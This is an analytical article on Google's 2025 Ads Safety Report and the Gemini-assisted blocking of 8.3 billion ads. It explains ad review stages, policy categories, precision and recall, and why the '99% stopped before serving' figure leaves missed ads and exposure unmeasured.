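# Google's report that Gemini helped block 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025

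## How an advertisement gets onto Google and where it can be stopped

On 16 April 2026 Google announced that it had blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements during 2025, with help from tools built on Gemini, its family of AI models. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, which gives the figure, links 602 million of those ads to scams. The others broke a wide range of rules, including those on trademarks and audience targeting, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing what the rules cover and at what stages Google can stop an ad.

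A policy-violating ad is one that breaks any of Google's advertising rules. Scam ads, which are meant to cheat people, are a much narrower category.

### From a new account to a live ad

Suppose a small shop that refurbishes old cameras wants to advertise. Google's checks start when the shop opens an account and enters its payment details, before any ad exists. *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (2025), by Google's general manager of ads safety, Alex Rodriguez, gives illegitimate payment information as an example of a fraud signal that Google can pick up during account setup. According to Google's *What happens if you violate our policies*, the company also automatically suspends any new account that a suspended advertiser opens, and related accounts, such as those that use the same payment method. It can do this only if it recognizes that the same person is behind the new account.

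The shop may also have to prove who it is. Google's *Advertiser verification* describes a gradual rollout that will eventually reach every advertiser, so some accounts can run ads before Google has checked who owns them. Google may ask for proof if an advertiser sells financial services, advertises on searches for brand names or behaves suspiciously, among other reasons. It may restrict some of the account's ads while it waits, and it pauses the account if the advertiser misses a deadline.

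Next the shop submits the creative, which is the ad's text, images or video. It also supplies the address of a landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad. Finally, it lists keywords, the search terms for which it wants the ad to appear. For a responsive search ad, a text format, the shop writes several headlines and descriptions, and Google assembles the ad from them.

Review starts automatically at this point and again after every edit. Google checks the ad's headline, description, keywords, destination, images and video. Most reviews finish within one business day, according to Google's *About the ad review process*. An ad that passes is marked "Eligible", while one that fails is marked "Disapproved" and cannot run anywhere. Automated models block some ads outright and flag harder cases for trained staff, whose decisions are then used to train the models.

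Some reviews now take much less than a day. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* says that by the end of 2025 the company was reviewing most new responsive search ads instantly and blocking harmful content at submission, though it had not yet extended this to some other formats. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads privacy and safety at Google, told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that analyzing the material in an ad used to take from a few seconds to minutes or longer and can now take milliseconds.

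The landing page is harder to check than the creative because it sits on a server that the advertiser controls. That server can send one page to Google's crawler (the program that fetches web pages for checking) and a different page to customers, which is called cloaking. Google's *Circumventing systems* gives the example of a website that shows Google a clothing sale but sells guns. An advertiser can also wait for approval and then swap the page.

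After the camera ad passes review, it still has to win a place in an auction, which Google runs each time somebody searches. According to Google, the system finds the ads whose keywords match the search, discards the ineligible ones, such as disapproved ads or ads aimed at another country, and ranks the rest. The ranking depends on factors including the bid, the quality of the ad and its website, and the context of the search. Because the system discards disapproved ads before the ranking, a higher bid cannot get them shown.

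Google can also leave an ad approved but cap how often it appears. Its policy on limited ad serving restricts impressions (single showings of an ad to a user) for advertisers that do not qualify, based on the account's maturity, industry, record of following the rules, verification status and user reports. Google's *Limited ad serving* applies this to ads that refer to another brand without making the relationship clear, so a new camera shop that names a famous manufacturer could be capped even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. PPC Land's *Unqualified advertisers lose unlimited Google Ads impressions by 2028* (2026) reported that Google widened the policy in August 2026 to cover all Google Ads, with a gradual rollout that should finish by 2028.

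An ad that gets through can appear on Google's own services, such as Search, YouTube and Gmail, or on other publishers' pages and apps. Google's *Display Network* says this wider network includes more than two million websites, videos and apps. Publishers can block an ad from their pages and report it. Google's *Report an ad in the Ad review center*, which explains how, says some ads may run before Google's specialists have checked them.

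The last check comes from users, who can report a suspicious ad and, if it looks like phishing, name the site it imitates. Google's *Report an ad* says that reporting an ad does not block it. Google reviews the complaint and acts if it finds reason to, and the ad may keep running until then. Google's *Updates to Limited ad serving Policy (June 2026)* (2026) also names persistent and disproportionate user reports as grounds for limiting an advertiser's impressions on certain searches.

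### Actions against ads and against accounts

Google therefore has several ways to intervene, and they differ a good deal in severity.

| Action | What Google does | What the advertiser can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the ad before anyone sees it | Fix the ad and send it back for review, or appeal |
| Remove | Takes down an ad that has already been live | Fix the ad and send it back for review, or appeal |
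| Restrict | Lets the ad run only for some audiences, places or advertisers | Run it within those limits, or seek certification where Google offers it |
| Limit impressions | Caps how often the ad appears in certain situations | Keep advertising, complete verification, or appeal |
| Pause | Halts the account until the advertiser completes verification | Complete the verification |
| Suspend | Closes the whole account | Appeal |

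Suspension is the most severe of these because it stops every ad in the account, including those that broke no rule. Google suspends an account immediately and without warning for what it calls egregious violations, meaning acts that are unlawful or pose significant harm. For other violations, it sends a warning at least seven days before suspending the account. Google also gives strikes for violations of certain policies after the first. The first strike freezes the account for three days, the second for seven, and the third leads to suspension. Accounts can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the content of their ads, such as an unpaid balance or a stranger's attempt to get in with stolen credentials.

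### What counts as a violation

Google divides its advertising policies into four broad areas: prohibited content, prohibited practices, restricted content, and editorial and technical standards. Prohibited content includes counterfeit goods, explosives and fake documents. Restricted content, which Google allows with limits, includes alcohol, gambling and many health products. A casino, for instance, may advertise if it has Google's certification, targets only approved countries, does not target minors, and puts information about responsible gambling on its landing page.

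"Abusing the ad network" covers attempts to trick Google's review or to use ads to spread harmful software, such as an ad that leads to a download containing a virus. Google's *Abusing the ad network* gives another example, the use of invisible characters to get ad text past a filter. The category also includes attempts to gain an unfair commercial advantage that aren't attacks, such as promoting the same shop from several accounts to show more than one ad at a time.

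Misrepresentation means deceiving people about a product, a price or a business. A fake discount store that takes payment and never delivers is a clear case, as is phishing, in which someone poses as a trusted organization to get passwords or card numbers. Hiding a loan's fees is also misrepresentation.

Malvertising, the use of paid ads to spread malicious software or lead people to phishing pages, can fall under either of these two groups. Google has no single policy group for it. An ad for an infected download falls under abuse of the ad network, while one for a fake bank login falls under misrepresentation. Help Net Security's *Google wipes out 602 million scam ads with Gemini on duty* describes malvertising as an ongoing problem on Google's network, with attackers posing as legitimate brands.

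Personalization rules restrict who sees an ad, so even an honest ad can break them. Google does not let advertisers in sensitive categories, including health, target audiences they have put together themselves, such as lists of customers or past visitors to a website. Search Engine Land gives the example of a rehab center, which may not show addiction ads across the internet to people who have visited its site. In the United States and Canada, Google also bars advertisers from targeting housing, job and consumer credit ads by age, gender, marital or parental status, or ZIP code. An advertiser can break these rules by accident because some campaign types use the advertiser's own audiences by default, according to Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*.

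The "Legal requirements" group covers ads that break the law of a place they target or breach trade sanctions. Google's *Legal requirements* reproduces a European rule against audiovisual advertising for medicines that are available only by prescription in the country concerned. A medicine may need a prescription in one country but not in its neighbor, so the same video ad can break the rule in the first country and be legal in the second.

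Google's advertising rules cover more than fraud, including the use of trademarks. Suppose a manufacturer that competes with the camera shop uses a rival brand's name in its ad. If the brand's owner complains, Google reviews the complaint and may restrict the use of the name. Google's *Trademarks* applies only to names in the ad itself, does not restrict most genuine resellers, and provides at least seven days' warning before any suspension. By contrast, Google's *Unacceptable business practices* classes phishing as egregious, and Google immediately closes the account behind an ad that leads to a fake email login page. If Google blocks both ads, they count equally in its total of blocked ads.

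### Judging an ad and matching its words

A large language model (LLM), such as Google's Gemini, is an AI model trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that can assess content according to written instructions. A keyword filter only compares the words in an ad with a list. If the list contains "miracle cure", the filter stops every ad with that phrase, including a health charity's warning against miracle cures, but misses a seller's ad that says "m1racle cure" or makes the same promise in other words. An LLM can process the whole ad alongside the written policy and classify it by what it offers. In principle, this lets the charity's ad through and catches the seller's despite the odd spelling, although LLMs also make mistakes.

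Google's announcement credits its latest models with a better grasp of intent than "earlier keyword-based systems". Rodriguez had already reported more than 50 enhancements to the company's LLMs during 2024, so the move from word lists to language models began before 2025. A fake camera shop can copy an honest one's ad word for word. The difference then lies in things like the age of the account and the pattern of its campaigns, which Google's models also consider. Cloaking is a problem for any model, because a model can only assess the page it receives.

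### Precision, recall and false positives

Any system that sorts ads into good and bad will mistake some good ads for bad ones and some bad ads for good ones. Suppose it reviews 10,000 ads, of which 100 break the rules.

| | Ads that break the rules | Ads that follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| System blocks the ad | 90 | 20 |
| System lets the ad run | 10 | 9,880 |

Precision is the share of blocked ads that broke the rules, here 90 out of 110, or about 82%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking ads that the system blocked, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The 20 legitimate ads that it blocked are false positives. A legitimate advertiser whose account Google suspends by mistake is also a false positive, and the damage is greater because the business may lose all of its advertising at once.

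Precision usually falls as recall rises. A stricter version of this system might block 300 ads, including 99 of the 100 violating ads. Recall would rise to 99%, but the system would also block 201 legitimate ads, and precision would fall to 33%. Blocking more ads therefore doesn't prove better judgment. If the company published only the total number of blocked ads, 110 in the first case and 300 in the second, readers couldn't calculate precision or recall. Recall is harder to measure because someone first has to find the violating ads that the system missed.

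## What Google counted in its report for 2025

The count of 8.3 billion blocked ads is one of eight headline figures in Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025. The others cover restricted ads, scam ads, advertiser accounts, changes to the rules, and the pages and sites of publishers, who earn money by showing Google's ads beside their own content. The 2024 report gives the same eight measures, and between the two years some rose and others fell.

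| What Google counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion | +63% |
| of these, scam ads | 415 million | 602 million | +45% |
| Ads restricted | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion | −47% |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million | −36% |
| of these, linked to scams | 5 million | 4 million | −20% |
| Publisher pages blocked or restricted | 1.3 billion | 480 million | −63% |
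| Publisher sites acted on | 220,000 | 245,000 | +11% |
| Policy updates | over 30 | 35 | |

Most of these are rounded minimums (Google writes "8.3B+"), so the percentages are approximate.

The 4.8 billion restricted ads include some from honest businesses, such as certified casinos, so adding them to the 8.3 billion blocked ads would overstate the number of "bad ads".

Accounts linked to scams made up about 16% of the accounts Google suspended. Google doesn't say which rules the other 21 million or so broke. It attributes the overall fall in suspensions to more precise enforcement.

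Google stopped or limited its ads on 480 million web pages because their content broke its rules for publishers. Sexual content accounted for 409 million of the pages, or 85%, and dangerous or derogatory content was second with 20.5 million. Google acts against a whole site when the violations are widespread or severe.

The 35 policy updates cover rules for both advertisers and publishers. That number is not unusual, as Google made 29 updates in 2022 and 31 in 2023. The updates vary in importance. Among the 2025 changes, PPC Land lists a tighter rule on phone numbers linked to fraud and a reorganization of the policy on dishonest behavior that only made it easier to read.

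### Which rules the ads broke

Google breaks the 8.3 billion down by policy. The table adds each policy's share of the total and the count for 2024.

| Policy | 2025 (millions) | Share of 8.3 billion | 2024 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing the ad network | 1,290 | 15.5% | 793.1 |
| Personalization | 755 | 9.1% | 491.3 |
| Legal requirements | 646.7 | 7.8% | 280.3 |
| Misrepresentation | 421.5 | 5.1% | 146.9 |
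| Trademark | 372.7 | 4.5% | 503.1 |
| Dating and companionship | 354.2 | 4.3% | not listed |
| Financial services | 327.8 | 3.9% | 193.7 |
| Sexual content ("adult content" in 2024) | 321 | 3.9% | 122.5 |
| Gambling and games | 270.7 | 3.3% | 146 |
| Copyright | 229.4 | 2.8% | 71.4 |
| Inappropriate content | 147 | 1.8% | 42 |
| Healthcare and medicines | 87.8 | 1.1% | 104.8 |
| Alcohol | 20.6 | 0.2% | 10.9 |
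| Enabling dishonest behavior | 13.1 | 0.2% | 8.8 |
| Dangerous products or services | 13.1 | 0.2% | 7.2 |
| Counterfeit goods | 0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.9 |

The figures for the listed policies add up to about 5.27 billion ads, so at least 3 billion ads, more than a third of the total, fall under none of them. Google notes that one ad may count under several policies, and any such double counting would make the number of unlisted ads larger. For example, if 500 million ads had each broken two of the listed policies, the table would cover only 4.77 billion different ads and leave out about 3.5 billion.

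The 2024 table has a similar gap. Its lines add up to 2.92 billion of the 5.1 billion ads, which leaves at least 2.2 billion unaccounted for. Google introduced the list as the policies it had enforced the most, and the smallest entry is counterfeit goods, with 890,000 ads. If the list included every policy above that level, each missing policy would account for fewer than 890,000 ads, and it would take more than 2,400 of them to fill the gap. Google has far fewer advertising policies than that. Either the list omits some large ones, or the total includes ads that Google stopped for reasons other than those policies.

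Many of the ads missing from the table may have been blocked under Google's editorial and technical standards, which cover problems such as broken links and have no line in the table. Those ads would be sloppy rather than dangerous, but Google has not said what the missing ads are.

The breakdown of restricted ads is even less complete. Its eight categories, the largest of which are legal requirements (504.4 million) and financial services (273.4 million), add up to 1.33 billion, so at least 3.4 billion of the 4.8 billion restricted ads have no listed reason.

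### How many of the ads were malicious

MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads* calls all the blocked ads "malicious," which Google's figures don't support. Google counted 602 million scam ads, about 7% of the total. It counted more than half as many trademark violations as scam ads, and its 2024 report notes that its trademark policy can block ads that the law permits.

The 602 million figure covers ads removed under the policies "most closely associated with scams", so it is not a complete count of malicious ads either. Google does not name these policies, but they must include more than misrepresentation, which accounts for only 421.5 million ads. It is also unclear whether an ad that spreads a virus without trying to sell anything would count as a scam.

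Counting every ad under misrepresentation and abuse of the ad network as malicious gives a higher estimate of at most 1.7 billion, or about a fifth of the total. This certainly includes some ads that are not malicious, such as those of a shop that advertises from two accounts to appear twice. It also leaves out any malicious ads among the 3 billion without a category. The true share could therefore be above or below a fifth, but nothing Google has published suggests that it is close to 100%.

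The size of the malvertising problem is even harder to estimate, because the 2025 report has no separate count of ads that led to malware or phishing. Google used to give such figures. Its *An advertising ecosystem that works for everyone* reported 79 million ads in 2017 that tried to send people to sites with malware, about 2.5% of that year's total. For 2018, Google counted roughly 58.8 million phishing ads, according to the text reprinted in B&T's *Google Pulls 2.3 Billion Bad Ads*. The only malware figure for 2025 is the 2 million publisher pages that Google acted on for malware or unwanted software.

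A count of ads also doesn't measure how many people saw them. Google's *How we fought bad ads, sites and scammers in 2016* describes a single sweep that took down 22 "tabloid cloakers", advertisers who disguise sales pitches as news stories. People had seen their ads more than 20 million times in one week. According to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026), the VAB, an American television industry group that competes with Google for advertising money, objected that Google's 2025 figures did not include how long scam ads were live or how many people viewed them.

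### The figures by country

Google also published short summaries for 14 markets. Each gives the number of ads removed and accounts suspended. Most of the coverage also includes a ranking of the most common violations, without counts.

| Market | Ads removed in 2025 | Accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 billion | 3.3 million |
| European Union | 1.6 billion | 2 million |
| India | 483.7 million | 1.7 million |
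| Australia | 438.6 million | 594,000 |
| New Zealand | 225 million | 45,000 |

The American figures come from MediaPost, the Indian ones from Outlook Business' *Google Blocks Over 483 Mn Bad Ads, Suspends 1.7 Mn Accounts*, and those for New Zealand from StopPress' *Google's Gemini blocked over 8.3 billion ads in 2025*. The figures bear little relation to population. Google removed nearly half as many ads in New Zealand, which has about 5 million people, as in India, which has more than 1.4 billion.

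Part of the reason may be how Google assigns an ad to a country. Neither Google's *Ads Safety Report* for the European Union, which gives a figure of 1.6 billion, nor its *Ads Safety Report* for Australia specifies whether the ads counted came from advertisers there or were aimed at users there. If the figures depend on where an ad was meant to appear, one ad aimed at both Australia and New Zealand could count in both. Adding the countries' figures together could therefore count some ads more than once, and a high figure does not prove that a country's users see more bad ads.

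The rankings are more informative because they show how the mix of violations varies by market. Abuse of the ad network ranks first in the United States and the EU. Trademark violations rank second in the EU but aren't in the American top five. In Australia, sexual content ranks first, followed by dating and companionship. AdNews' headline, *Sexual content is the top reason ads are being removed from Google*, is therefore right for Australia, but sexual content ranks only eighth worldwide among the listed policies. Violations of legal requirements rank third worldwide but aren't in the top five in any of the three markets, so a large share of them probably comes from elsewhere.

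### The count since 2011

Google has published a yearly total since 2011. Restricted ads first appeared in the figures for 2020.

| Year | Ads blocked or removed | Ads restricted | Publisher pages acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 130 million | | |
| 2012 | 220 million | | |
| 2013 | 350 million | | |
| 2014 | 524 million | | |
| 2015 | 780 million | | |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | | |
| 2017 | 3.2 billion | | |
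| 2018 | 2.3 billion | | |
| 2019 | 2.7 billion | | 21 million |
| 2020 | 3.1 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 2021 | 3.4 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2022 | 5.2 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 6.9 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 9.1 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 4.8 billion | 480 million |

Most of the figures come from Google's own publications. These include *Making our ads better for everyone* (2012) for the first year, *What billions of bad ads taught us* for 2015, and, for recent years, *Our annual Ads Safety Report* (Spencer, 2021), *Our 2021 Ads Safety Report* (Spencer, 2022), *Our 2022 Ads Safety Report* (Borgia, 2023) and *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report* (Lennox, 2024). A few figures come from press coverage of Google's announcements. The totals for 2012 to 2014 are from TechSpot, the total for 2019 is from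 Search Engine Land's *Google blocked 3.4 billion ads, suspended 5.6 million accounts in 2021*, the figure for publisher pages in 2019 is from MediaPost, and the figure for restricted ads in 2023 is from Marketing-Interactive.

The total rose by 3.2 billion in 2025, the largest increase in a single year, although it grew faster in percentage terms in 2016 and 2017. It has fallen twice, in 2018 and 2024.

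### Why the total rose in 2025

Google says its Gemini-powered tools have made it much better at detecting bad ads. It also attributes the rise in blocked ads partly to scammers' growing use of generative AI to produce deceptive content in bulk, according to the TechCrunch article *Google is now targeting bad ads over bad actors* (Singh, 2026).

Scammers' use of AI can explain only a small part of the rise if Google's scam count is even roughly complete. Scam ads increased by 187 million, about 6% of the total increase. The share could be larger if that count misses many scams. For instance, misrepresentation nearly tripled, and misrepresentation and abuse of the ad network together rose by about 770 million, roughly a quarter of the total increase. But abuse of the ad network was still below its 2022 level of 1.36 billion, which MobileSyrup (2023) reported before Google began using Gemini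 to enforce its ad policies.

Google doesn't publish a count of AI-generated ads. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that enforcement depends on which policies an ad violates, not on how it was made, and that many AI-generated ads come from legitimate businesses and follow the rules. This policy is sensible, since a camera shop that uses AI to write an honest headline has done nothing wrong, but it also means that outsiders can't check how much of the rise is due to AI.

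Another possibility is that advertisers submitted more ads. Google does not publish how many it receives, so outsiders cannot calculate what share broke the rules. If advertisers had submitted 100 billion ads in 2024 and 163 billion in 2025, that share would not have changed, even though the number blocked rose from 5.1 billion to 8.3 billion. In the first report, the number and the share moved in opposite directions. Search Engine Land's *Google Disapproved 134M Ads And Disabled More Than 800K AdWords Accounts* put the increase in disapproved ads in 2011 at 136%, while Google announced that the percentage of bad ads had fallen by more than half.

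Better detection and new rules can greatly change the counts. The number of publisher pages Google acted against grew about 60-fold in 2020, after it invested in automated scanning and added several policies. Personalization violations rose from 452,000 ads in 2020, according to Google's *Ads Safety Report* (2021), to 755 million in 2025. It is hard to believe that advertisers became over 1,600 times more likely to break those rules in five years. Google introduced a policy on housing, job and credit ads in 2020, and it has presumably also become better at finding violations. But better detection does not always raise a count. The number of publisher pages fell by 63% in 2025, although AI contributed to about 97% of those actions in both 2024 and 2025.

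Google also changed where it intervenes. Mir reports in *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* that Sharma said at the briefing that Gemini lets the company work "at the creative level", meaning on individual ads. This affects the total because an account that Google closes at sign-up never submits any ads to block. In 2024 Google closed the vast majority of its 39.2 million suspended accounts before they had shown an ad. If it now leaves more accounts open and blocks their ads one by one, the ad count goes up even if advertisers behave as before. India fits this pattern. Suspensions there fell by about 40%, while ads removed nearly doubled from 247.4 million in 2024, a figure given in Outlook Business' *Google Suspends 2.9 Million Indian Ads Accounts, Removes 247 Million Ads*.

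Finally, Google may have changed what it counts. It has corrected a figure for this reason before. In 2021 MediaPost reported that Google had stopped ads on more than 1.6 million publisher sites in 2020. Google later cut the number to 150,000, explaining that the original had included measures that did not result in action against a whole site. The 2025 report has a new line for dating and companionship, with 354 million ads, and Google doesn't say whether it counted such ads under another policy in 2024.

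The most important change may be the fall in restricted ads, which was more than 4 billion. The total of blocked, removed and restricted ads also fell, from 14.2 billion in 2024 to 13.1 billion in 2025. PPC Land suggests that Google's models now block some ads they would previously have restricted, but notes that Google has not said so. The breakdown by policy can't confirm this, because the whole decline in restrictions was among ads for which Google lists no reason. Restrictions in the listed categories rose from 1.16 billion to 1.33 billion.

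## What "over 99% stopped before serving" measures

Google has worded its 99% figure for 2025 in two ways. In the statistics of its *Ads Safety Report*, Google writes that of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed, it "stopped over 99% before they were ever seen by anyone". In the announcement, it writes that its systems "caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". The report also uses the second wording further down, and a Google vice president repeated it in December 2026 (Courington, *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, 2026).

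The first wording describes a share of the ads Google caught, while the second, read literally, describes a share of all the ads that broke the rules, including those Google never noticed.

### Two denominators

Let B be the number of violating ads that Google blocked before serving, R the number it removed after they had run, and U the number it never caught. The two wordings then correspond to two fractions:

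- Pre-serving share = B / (B + R)
- Share of all violating ads stopped before serving = B / (B + R + U)

B and R add up to the 8.3 billion. Google doesn't publish U and can't get it from its enforcement records, because U is the number of ads missing from those records. The second fraction is the recall of Google's checks before serving.

If Google stopped exactly 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before serving them, it blocked 8,217 million at that stage and removed the other 83 million after they ran. "Over 99%" therefore means that up to about 83 million ads ran. The number could be much lower, about 42 million at 99.5% or 8 million at 99.9%.

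The next table keeps B at 8,217 million and R at 83 million and tries several invented values for U.

| Violating ads never caught (invented) | Pre-serving share | Share of all violating ads stopped before serving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 83 million | 99% | 98% |
| 500 million | 99% | 93% |
| 2 billion | 99% | 80% |
| 8.3 billion | 99% | 50% |

The middle column never changes, so the published figure is compatible with both excellent and poor protection. The broader claim may still be true, but only if R and U total less than about 84 million ads. Outsiders know that U is not zero. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* describes ads that got past Google's checks, though a few thousand ads would barely change either fraction.

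The percentage also covers every kind of violation, from trademark disputes to fake banks, and Google gives no separate figure for scams. Google could have stopped anywhere from about 86% to 100% of its 602 million scam ads before they ran, depending on how many of the 83 million ads that ran first were scams. The report doesn't narrow that range, and scam ads may well be harder to stop than the average violation, since their makers design them to pass review.

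### How the share can rise without better protection

The pre-serving share rises when Google finds fewer of the bad ads that are already running. If Google had ignored every complaint about live ads in 2025, R would have been zero and the share 100%, but users would have been worse off. Google acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, which probably added to R and lowered the share slightly, although it was good for users.

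Mistakes can also raise the figure, because B includes any legitimate ads that Google wrongly blocked. If Google had mistakenly blocked another billion legitimate ads before serving, its pre-serving share would have risen from 99% to 99.1%.

B also depends on what Google treats as one ad. According to Mir, Sharma said at the briefing that advertisers now get feedback on violations while they are still writing a responsive search ad. An advertiser who gets an instant rejection can change a word and try again within seconds. Google doesn't say in the report whether each rejected attempt adds one to the total. If it does, faster review would increase B even if the number of bad advertisers stayed the same.

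Finally, Google decides what counts as a violation. In atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026), a developer describes a YouTube ad that imitated the iPhone's "Storage Full" alert. The developer reported it twice, and both times Google replied that it was fine. When asked about the same ad, Gemini flagged it as deceptive within seconds. This is a single case, and judging one ad that a person already suspects is much easier than screening billions without blocking honest ones. But it shows a gap in the count, because an ad that Google has reviewed and cleared is in neither B nor R, and it belongs in U by the developer's standard but not by Google's.

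### Ads, impressions and time online

Even an accurate value of U would be a poor measure of how many people saw bad ads. Suppose one scam ad runs for ten minutes and gets 200 impressions, while another runs for ten days and gets 2 million. Each adds one to R, although the second reached far more people. If the 83 million ads had averaged 10 impressions each before removal, users would have seen them 830 million times. With an average of 1,000, the total would be 83 billion.

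A scam campaign can also succeed when most of its ads are blocked. If a scammer submits 100 versions of an ad for a fake investment and Google blocks 99, Google has stopped 99% of the ads, but one is still online and the scammer can spend the whole budget on it.

The ads in the NYU study show how far the two measures can diverge. There were only thousands of them, compared with 8.3 billion blocked ads, but users in Europe alone may have seen them up to 100 million times, according to Jaroszewski's article *Fałszywe reklamy w Google. Coś tu się nie zgadza* on the Polish technology site Telepolis.

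The VAB, the television trade body, objected to this lack of exposure data in September 2026. Its analysis, "Bad Actors", also argued, according to MediaPost, that Google attracts many scam artists and is arguably a less safe place to advertise than television.

VAB's *Transparency & Brand Safety*, a campaign page, clearly shows the group's rivalry with Google. It urges marketers to take back control of their brands and criticizes the shift of power to "walled gardens", the industry's term for large platforms that control their own data. The comparison with television is also weak. A count of blocked ads reflects how many people tried to misuse Google's network, and a network that anyone can join with a payment card will attract more of them than a TV channel that sells airtime to far fewer companies. Comparing the two would require the share of ads shown on each that were fraudulent.

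The objection about missing data is sound, whoever makes it. Google's closest answer is in its April announcement, which predates the critique and says that when a threat slips through, "we can neutralize it quickly". It doesn't give a time in hours or days.

Google already publishes similar data for videos. In 2025 the VAB used YouTube's own removal data to criticize the site, and found that more than half of the removed videos had at least one view, according to Tubefilter's *A TV ad group wants YouTube to clean up its slop* (2025). The total number of views was unclear. A similar breakdown of ads by impressions (zero, under 100, under 10,000 and more) would answer much of the VAB's objection. Google must have the data, since it charges advertisers by impressions and clicks. The Media Rating Council, an American body that accredits audience measurement, has certified Google's counts of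 ad clicks and video ad impressions, according to Google's *Description of Methodology*.

### Gemini's share of the result

Press coverage has tended to credit Gemini alone. An Associated Press story in Newsday said Gemini "was able to catch over 99%" of the violating ads, and Dataconomy wrote that AI had identified and blocked them. Google more carefully credits "Gemini-powered tools" in its announcement, and Courington writes that Gemini "helped".

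No published figure separates Gemini's contribution from that of Google's other ad enforcement. The same Associated Press story mentions a team of thousands who write and enforce Google's ad policies, along with advertiser verification. Sharma described a system that combines information about the ad, the landing page, the account's history and the behavior of the people managing the account. If such a system blocks an ad from a week-old account with a suspicious landing page, an older model that looked only at the account might have blocked it too.

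The report's only figure for AI's share, 97% of actions on publisher pages, doesn't isolate Gemini either, because Google used other AI models for years before Gemini existed. Google says only that AI "contributed" to those actions, which could mean anything from making the decision to queuing the page for a person to review.

PPC Land calls the 99% a new benchmark compared with earlier years, when Google caught significant numbers of ads only after they had run. The size of the improvement is unknown because the 2025 report doesn't give the share stopped before serving in 2024. Even with good data, a comparison over time would be inconclusive, because scammers' methods and Google's rules also changed.

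A controlled test would be more informative. Google could run a random sample of new ads through its review system twice, once with Gemini and once without, and have people check every ad the two versions disagreed on. The extra violations found, minus the extra honest ads blocked, would be Gemini's contribution. Google may well have run tests like this before replacing its old system, but it hasn't published any results.

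### The revenue objection

Google earns money from ads only when they run. Its net worldwide ad revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to Emarketer figures in the Associated Press story. Critics can therefore argue that Google has a reason to be slow or lenient with advertisers who pay well. Google can't refute them with the pre-serving share, because it doesn't count ads that Google chooses to leave alone.

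Google says publicly that its business depends on trust. In its announcement, the company says stopping bad actors early builds trust in ads and in the businesses behind them. Sharma said the goal was "to stop badness before it is ever exposed to any user", called the 99% threshold the company's "North Star" and said there was room to improve.

The auction also makes Google's incentive to allow a scam ad smaller than the revenue from that ad, because another advertiser can take the slot. Take a simplified auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A scammer bids $3 for a click, and two honest shops bid $2 and $1.80. The scammer wins and pays Google $2. If Google blocks the scammer, the first shop wins and pays $1.80, so Google loses 20 cents rather than $2. The loss is larger when few honest advertisers want the same slot.

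Google's size may help too. When Google published its figures for 2016, AdExchanger quoted an industry source who said that Google didn't have to worry about losing revenue, while smaller ad-buying platforms, struggling to keep their market share, had little incentive to cut off paying customers, even those with bad ads. That was an opinion about the market a decade ago. The objection is still a reason to want evidence from outside the company, but it doesn't show that Google has held back.

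### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires information that Google's voluntary report doesn't include. Under Article 15, companies that use automated tools to moderate content must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of those tools. Most services must report once a year, but the largest must report every six months and, under Article 42, break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

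In 2023 the European Commission put five Google services in the largest category: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. Google Ads is not on that list, although its ads appear on several of the listed services. The Act's definition of moderation covers action against user material that breaks a service's terms, which is broad enough to include ads. But an error rate for YouTube videos or map reviews doesn't measure how well Google judges ads, and neither does a rate that combines ads with other content. Google's global *Ads Safety Report* contains no error rate for the company's decisions on ads.

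Even a separate error rate for ads might leave U unknown, because the Act does not prescribe a formula. If a company counts the removals it later reversed, it measures false positives among advertisers who appealed. The violating ads that its tools missed don't affect that number.

The Act's advertising transparency rules are more useful for measuring exposure. Under Article 39, the largest services must keep a public archive of the ads they show, including how many people each ad reached.

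### Estimating the missing number

Google could estimate both exposure and U by checking a random sample of the impressions it serves. If it served a trillion impressions in a year (an invented figure) and sampled 100,000 at random, each sampled impression would represent 10 million. Trained reviewers would examine the ad shown in each sampled impression and its landing page as the user saw it.

If 200 of the sampled impressions came from violating ads, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, or roughly 2 billion impressions. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 0.03 percentage points.

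Turning impressions into a number of ads takes another step, because a random impression is more likely to come from an ad that ran often. Suppose 150 of the 200 came from ads that Google had not caught. They represent 1.5 billion impressions. If each uncaught ad had run 50,000 times, U would be 30,000. If each had run only 100 times, U would be 15 million. In practice the ads would differ, so Google would weight each sampled impression by the number of times its ad had run:

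U ≈ (M / n) × the sum of 1/m

M is the total number of impressions, n is the sample size, and m is the number of impressions of the ad in question. The sum runs over the sampled impressions that came from uncaught violating ads. The estimate of U is unreliable for ads that ran only a few times, since the sample will rarely include them. A second sample, drawn from the list of ads rather than from impressions, would handle those ads better.

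Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem than chance. If reviewers wrongly failed one legitimate ad in 1,000, they would add about 100 false violations to the 200 real ones and overstate the rate by 50%. A second reviewer should therefore check every ad that the first one fails. Outside auditors would also have to choose the sample or repeat some of the reviews, because otherwise the estimate would depend on Google's own view of what breaks the rules.

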